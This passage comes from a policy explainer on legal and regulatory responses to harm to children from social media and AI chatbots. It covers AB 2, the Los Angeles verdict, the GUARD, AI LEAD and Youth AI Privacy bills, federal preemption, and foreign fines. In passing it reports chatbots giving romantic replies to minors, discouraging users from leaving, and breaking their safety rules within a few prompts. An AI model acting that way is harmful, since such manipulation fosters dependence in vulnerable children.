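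Newsom signed 12 other child-safety bills that day, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One bars social media platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay and personalised feeds. Because it applies to every platform, it avoids the competitive disadvantage that kept the New Mexico judge from ordering similar limits. Another puts a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, the local news site DanvilleSanRamon reported.

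### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded a young woman $6 million in damages against Meta and Google's YouTube, half compensatory and half punitive. She had started using YouTube and Instagram as a child, and the jury found that the companies' negligence had contributed to her addiction and mental health problems. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

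Because of Section 230, her lawyers had to concentrate on how the companies had designed their apps, including features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos. Public Knowledge notes that many similar suits have failed because judges decided that claims supposedly about design were really about content.

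Families make the same kind of argument about chatbots' memory, human mannerisms and replies that discourage a user from leaving. The verdict also shows that a design case can succeed without strict liability, since the judge had rejected the product liability claims in 2023 and let the negligence claim proceed. The Raines also have a negligence claim, so they could rely on it in the same way.

Chatbot cases differ from social media cases in ways that help each side. Section 230 probably doesn't cover words that a company's own model generated, so the family may not have to separate the design from the content to avoid it. The family also has the full conversation, while someone who says that Instagram harmed her must reconstruct what years of scrolling did. But a family that blames a chatbot's romantic replies is asking the jury to judge words, which raises First Amendment issues, whereas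 a jury can blame infinite scroll without doing that.

A company would find it awkward to use the Section 230 and free-speech defences together. To invoke Section 230, it has to argue that the chatbot's words came from someone else, but the free-speech defence is stronger if the words express the company's own choices. The company can argue the two in the alternative, or rely on users' right to receive the words, as Character.AI did, but the family's lawyers can use each argument against the other.

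Causation also differs between the cases. The woman in Los Angeles survived, could testify and claimed a gradual injury to which several things might have contributed, whereas the parents of a child who died must link a chatbot to one act. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and Meta argues that it should be overturned under Section 230.

The award was trivial for the defendants. Meta's revenue was about $164 billion in 2024, so it took in $6 million roughly every 20 minutes. The threat comes from the thousands of people who have filed similar claims, since a thousand awards of that size would cost $6 billion.

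### AB 2 and the price of injuring a child

AB 2, which Newsom also signed on September 10, 2026, increases such awards. A social media platform that negligently injures a child will owe either $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual damages, whichever is larger, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026). If the rule had applied in Los Angeles and the $3 million in compensation had counted as a child's actual damages, tripling would have raised it to $9 million.

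The law applies only to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue. It excludes cases pending on or before January 1, 2027, and expires in 2035. Its author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, said the platforms "will change their design when it hurts them in the wallet". KALW's *Bill aims to increase penalties for social media abuse of minors* (2026) reported that he considered Meta's $17.1 billion settlement with the states too small because Meta can spread it over ten years.

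AB 2 raises the amount a family can win, but the family must still prove that the platform was careless and that this caused the injury. In the earlier worked example, tripling the damages would not deter the startup any further, because it already stands to lose all it has. But AB 2 has a revenue threshold, so it mostly affects companies that can pay, and for them the expected cost of an injury roughly triples.

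ChatGPT and Character.AI's app are not obviously social media platforms, so most of the chatbot lawsuits would fall outside AB 2. Chatbots inside social networks may be an exception, because the text makes the platform liable for negligently injuring a child and doesn't specify which feature must cause the injury. A family could therefore try to use it to sue over Meta AI on Instagram, My AI on Snapchat or Grok on X. If courts accepted this, Meta would face triple damages for a conversation that would cost OpenAI only ordinary damages. An opinion piece in Fair Observer called for an equivalent law for all chatbots.

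Technology companies will probably challenge some of these laws. Their trade group NetChoice has challenged several of California's earlier rules on children and the internet in court, usually on free-speech grounds. The parts of Adam's Law that restrict what a chatbot may say, such as the rule on flattery, seem more vulnerable to a challenge than the time limits or the duty to assess risks.

### The bills in Congress

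The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that it has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must start again.

**The AI LEAD Act.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced this bill in September 2025. According to the law-firm blog Product Law Perspective, it would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when one causes harm. That would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product or a service. The bill doesn't set fixed damages for a child's injury, so an award would depend on the harm.

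According to Public Knowledge, the bill would also require a developer whose system caused harm to show that it had used a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. In many states the family currently has to propose the safer design, often before it has seen how the product works. Courts would presume that a danger was not "open and obvious" to a user under 18, so a company could not easily argue that a 14-year-old should have recognized the danger.

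The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the **GUARD Act**, a bill from Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly or recklessly offer minors chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct, according to Senator Blumenthal's office. Penalties would reach up to $100,000, and chatbots would have to verify users' ages, according to Particle News' *Senate Committee Advances GUARD Act to Restrict AI Chatbots for Minors*.

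For a large company, $100,000 matters much less than a criminal conviction. The word "recklessly" could be important because prosecutors would not need to prove managers wanted the conversations to happen. Meta's safety staff, for example, warned that its chatbot would break its rules within a few prompts. If such a warning reached managers who then kept the product available to teenagers, a prosecutor could cite it as evidence of recklessness.

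Senator Ed Markey's bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, would reduce what companies gain from children's use of chatbots. It would stop companies from training models on minors' personal data, showing minors advertisements or profiling them, and it would limit chatbots' memory to recent information. It would also ban push alerts and other features that encourage minors to use a chatbot for longer, and fund research every year, according to Fair Observer. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in August 2026.

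In the worked example, this would reduce the $40 million that the startup earned by launching early. It works even against a company with no assets, because it doesn't depend on collecting money afterwards. But early users also attract investors, as Character.AI's did, and the bill wouldn't reduce that benefit.

The committee approved four child-safety bills that day, setting up a clash with a House package that several senators have called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. It approved one of them, the Kids Online Safety Act, unanimously, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The Senate version would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, Nonnecke writes. The House had passed its package by a large majority in late June, PYMNTS's *House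 Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported. Almost everyone in Congress seems to want some law on this subject, but the two chambers disagree about what companies should have to do.

### Whether Congress will override the states

No federal law in force overrides California's chatbot rules. In December 2025 President Donald Trump warned states not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Trump's December order could not cancel a state law by itself, and it called for a federal law that would leave states' child-safety protections in place.

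Several proposals in 2026 would have gone further than the order. A House draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Days later, the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

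Democrats won both chambers in November, which upended Republican plans for an override, according to Rijo's *Democrats win Congress* (2026). That makes a broad override less likely but doesn't rule one out, since Trahan, who co-wrote the House draft, is a Democrat. The wording would matter to families, because a law that overrode only state AI statutes would remove their claims under SB 243 and Adam's Law but could still allow ordinary negligence suits like the Raines'.

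Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress. Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states, including Iowa and Kansas. Those two states had sued OpenAI three weeks before the election, and their new attorneys general will have to decide whether to continue the cases.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

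The commission sent its September 2025 orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked about safety tests and age limits, and also how the companies make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters. Those answers could show whether a company had weighed the risk to children against the value of an early launch.

The commission does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. Its studies are often slow. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024, and a chatbot company can release many new models in that time. The inquiry imposed no fine and changed no rule, so it has directly added little to the cost of a harmful release beyond the expense of answering. But the companies learned that the commission might later compare their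 answers with their public promises.

### Rules in Australia, Britain and the European Union

Regulators abroad can already impose fines far larger than most American penalties for a single violation.

| Place | Rule in force | Maximum fine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Since March 2026, companion chatbots must use age assurance before giving access to sexual or self-harm material | A$49.5 million | The fine does not grow with the company's revenue |
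| United Kingdom | Since July 2025, services covered by the Online Safety Act must protect children from harmful content | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | The Act did not clearly cover every one-to-one chatbot |
| European Union | Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI that exploits a child's age to distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater for a large company | Regulators must establish exploitation and a risk of significant harm |

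A fine based on revenue scales with the size of the company. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, so a 10% fine would be $35 billion. A fixed fine of A$49.5 million would ruin the maker of a small companion app, but Alphabet takes in that much in less than an hour and a half.

Britain wrote its Online Safety Act mainly for social networks and search engines. The Act covers services where users share characters, such as Character.AI, more clearly than chatbots that only talk with one person. This gap matters because the conversations in the American lawsuits were private. In February 2026, the British government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content.

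Australia has barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts since December 2025, but the ban does not cover most chatbots. The country's rules for companion chatbots restrict only certain kinds of material and do not directly address dependence. A chatbot could avoid sexual and self-harm content and still encourage a lonely 13-year-old to talk to it for six hours a day.

None of these fines goes to an injured child, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. Member states must apply it from December 9, 2026, and it covers only products that companies put on the market after that date. It treats software as a product, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness and covers medically recognised harm to mental health. European families will therefore avoid some of the arguments that American courts have heard since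 the Garcia case. They will still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, though judges can ease that burden in technically complex cases. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective.

### The objection to age checks and bans

Public Knowledge objects that rules meant to protect children from chatbots can backfire. To keep out minors, a company has to check everyone, so adults may have to show an identity document or scan their faces before asking a private question. These checks put users' privacy at risk. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. A chatbot company could hold more sensitive records that link a verified identity to conversations about suicide, sex or an abusive parent.

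Children can also lose access to useful chatbots. The group says the GUARD Act defines chatbots so broadly that it would in effect shut out everyone under 18. Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates have also called the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*. Hawley replied that the bill doesn't ban chatbots altogether and that companies could still offer children suitable products for learning and leisure, IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reported. The ban covers companions, but a teenager can use ChatGPT as one, and a company facing criminal penalties might exclude minors rather than argue about whether its chatbot counts as a companion.

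A ban can also weaken the incentive to make products safer. Public Knowledge argues that under the GUARD Act, companies could operate freely as long as they kept children out. Some children would still get in by borrowing an adult's account or lying about their age, and they would be using a product that wasn't designed for them. The group prefers Character.AI's first change after Garcia sued, which gave minors a separate, more restricted model.

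Nonnecke proposes regulating chatbot design through a duty of care, which would require companies to prevent foreseeable harm without excluding children. Toys and cars also stayed on the market after safety rules were introduced. She points out that the US government's five-star crash ratings made safety a selling point for cars. That precedent is encouraging, but car buyers can see the ratings, while Adam's Law requires companies to publish only a high-level summary of each audit, which may not let a parent compare two chatbots. Experts also disagree more about how a chatbot should reply to a troubled teenager than engineers do about how to judge a crash test.

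The privacy objection is weaker against Adam's Law than against the GUARD Act. A company can use an age signal from the device's operating system or app store instead of collecting identity documents, though the signal is accurate only if someone entered the right age when setting up the device. A company can also skip the age check and give every user the protections meant for children. Adults would then face the same time limits and memory restrictions unless the company actually knew they were adults, so most large companies will probably check ages.

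Knowing a user's age has a safety benefit that the objection tends to omit. In Mock and colleagues' test, chatbots failed far less often when the researchers told them the user was a teenager and that safety came first. A company that knows a user is 13 can change its chatbot's behaviour without blocking the child. But a law that excludes 13-year-olds gives up that benefit and any help they now get from chatbots.

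Public Knowledge also doubts that the AI LEAD Act is needed, since existing product liability law may already cover chatbots. It warns that small open-source developers could face ruinous claims over what others do with their models, while OpenAI is worth so much that an occasional wrongful-death suit is only a nuisance. This is a fair criticism of a rule that treats a volunteer and a giant company alike. It is also a reason to set penalties by revenue or by the number of children affected, because a company has little financial reason to delay a launch if a suit over a child's death is only a nuisance to it.
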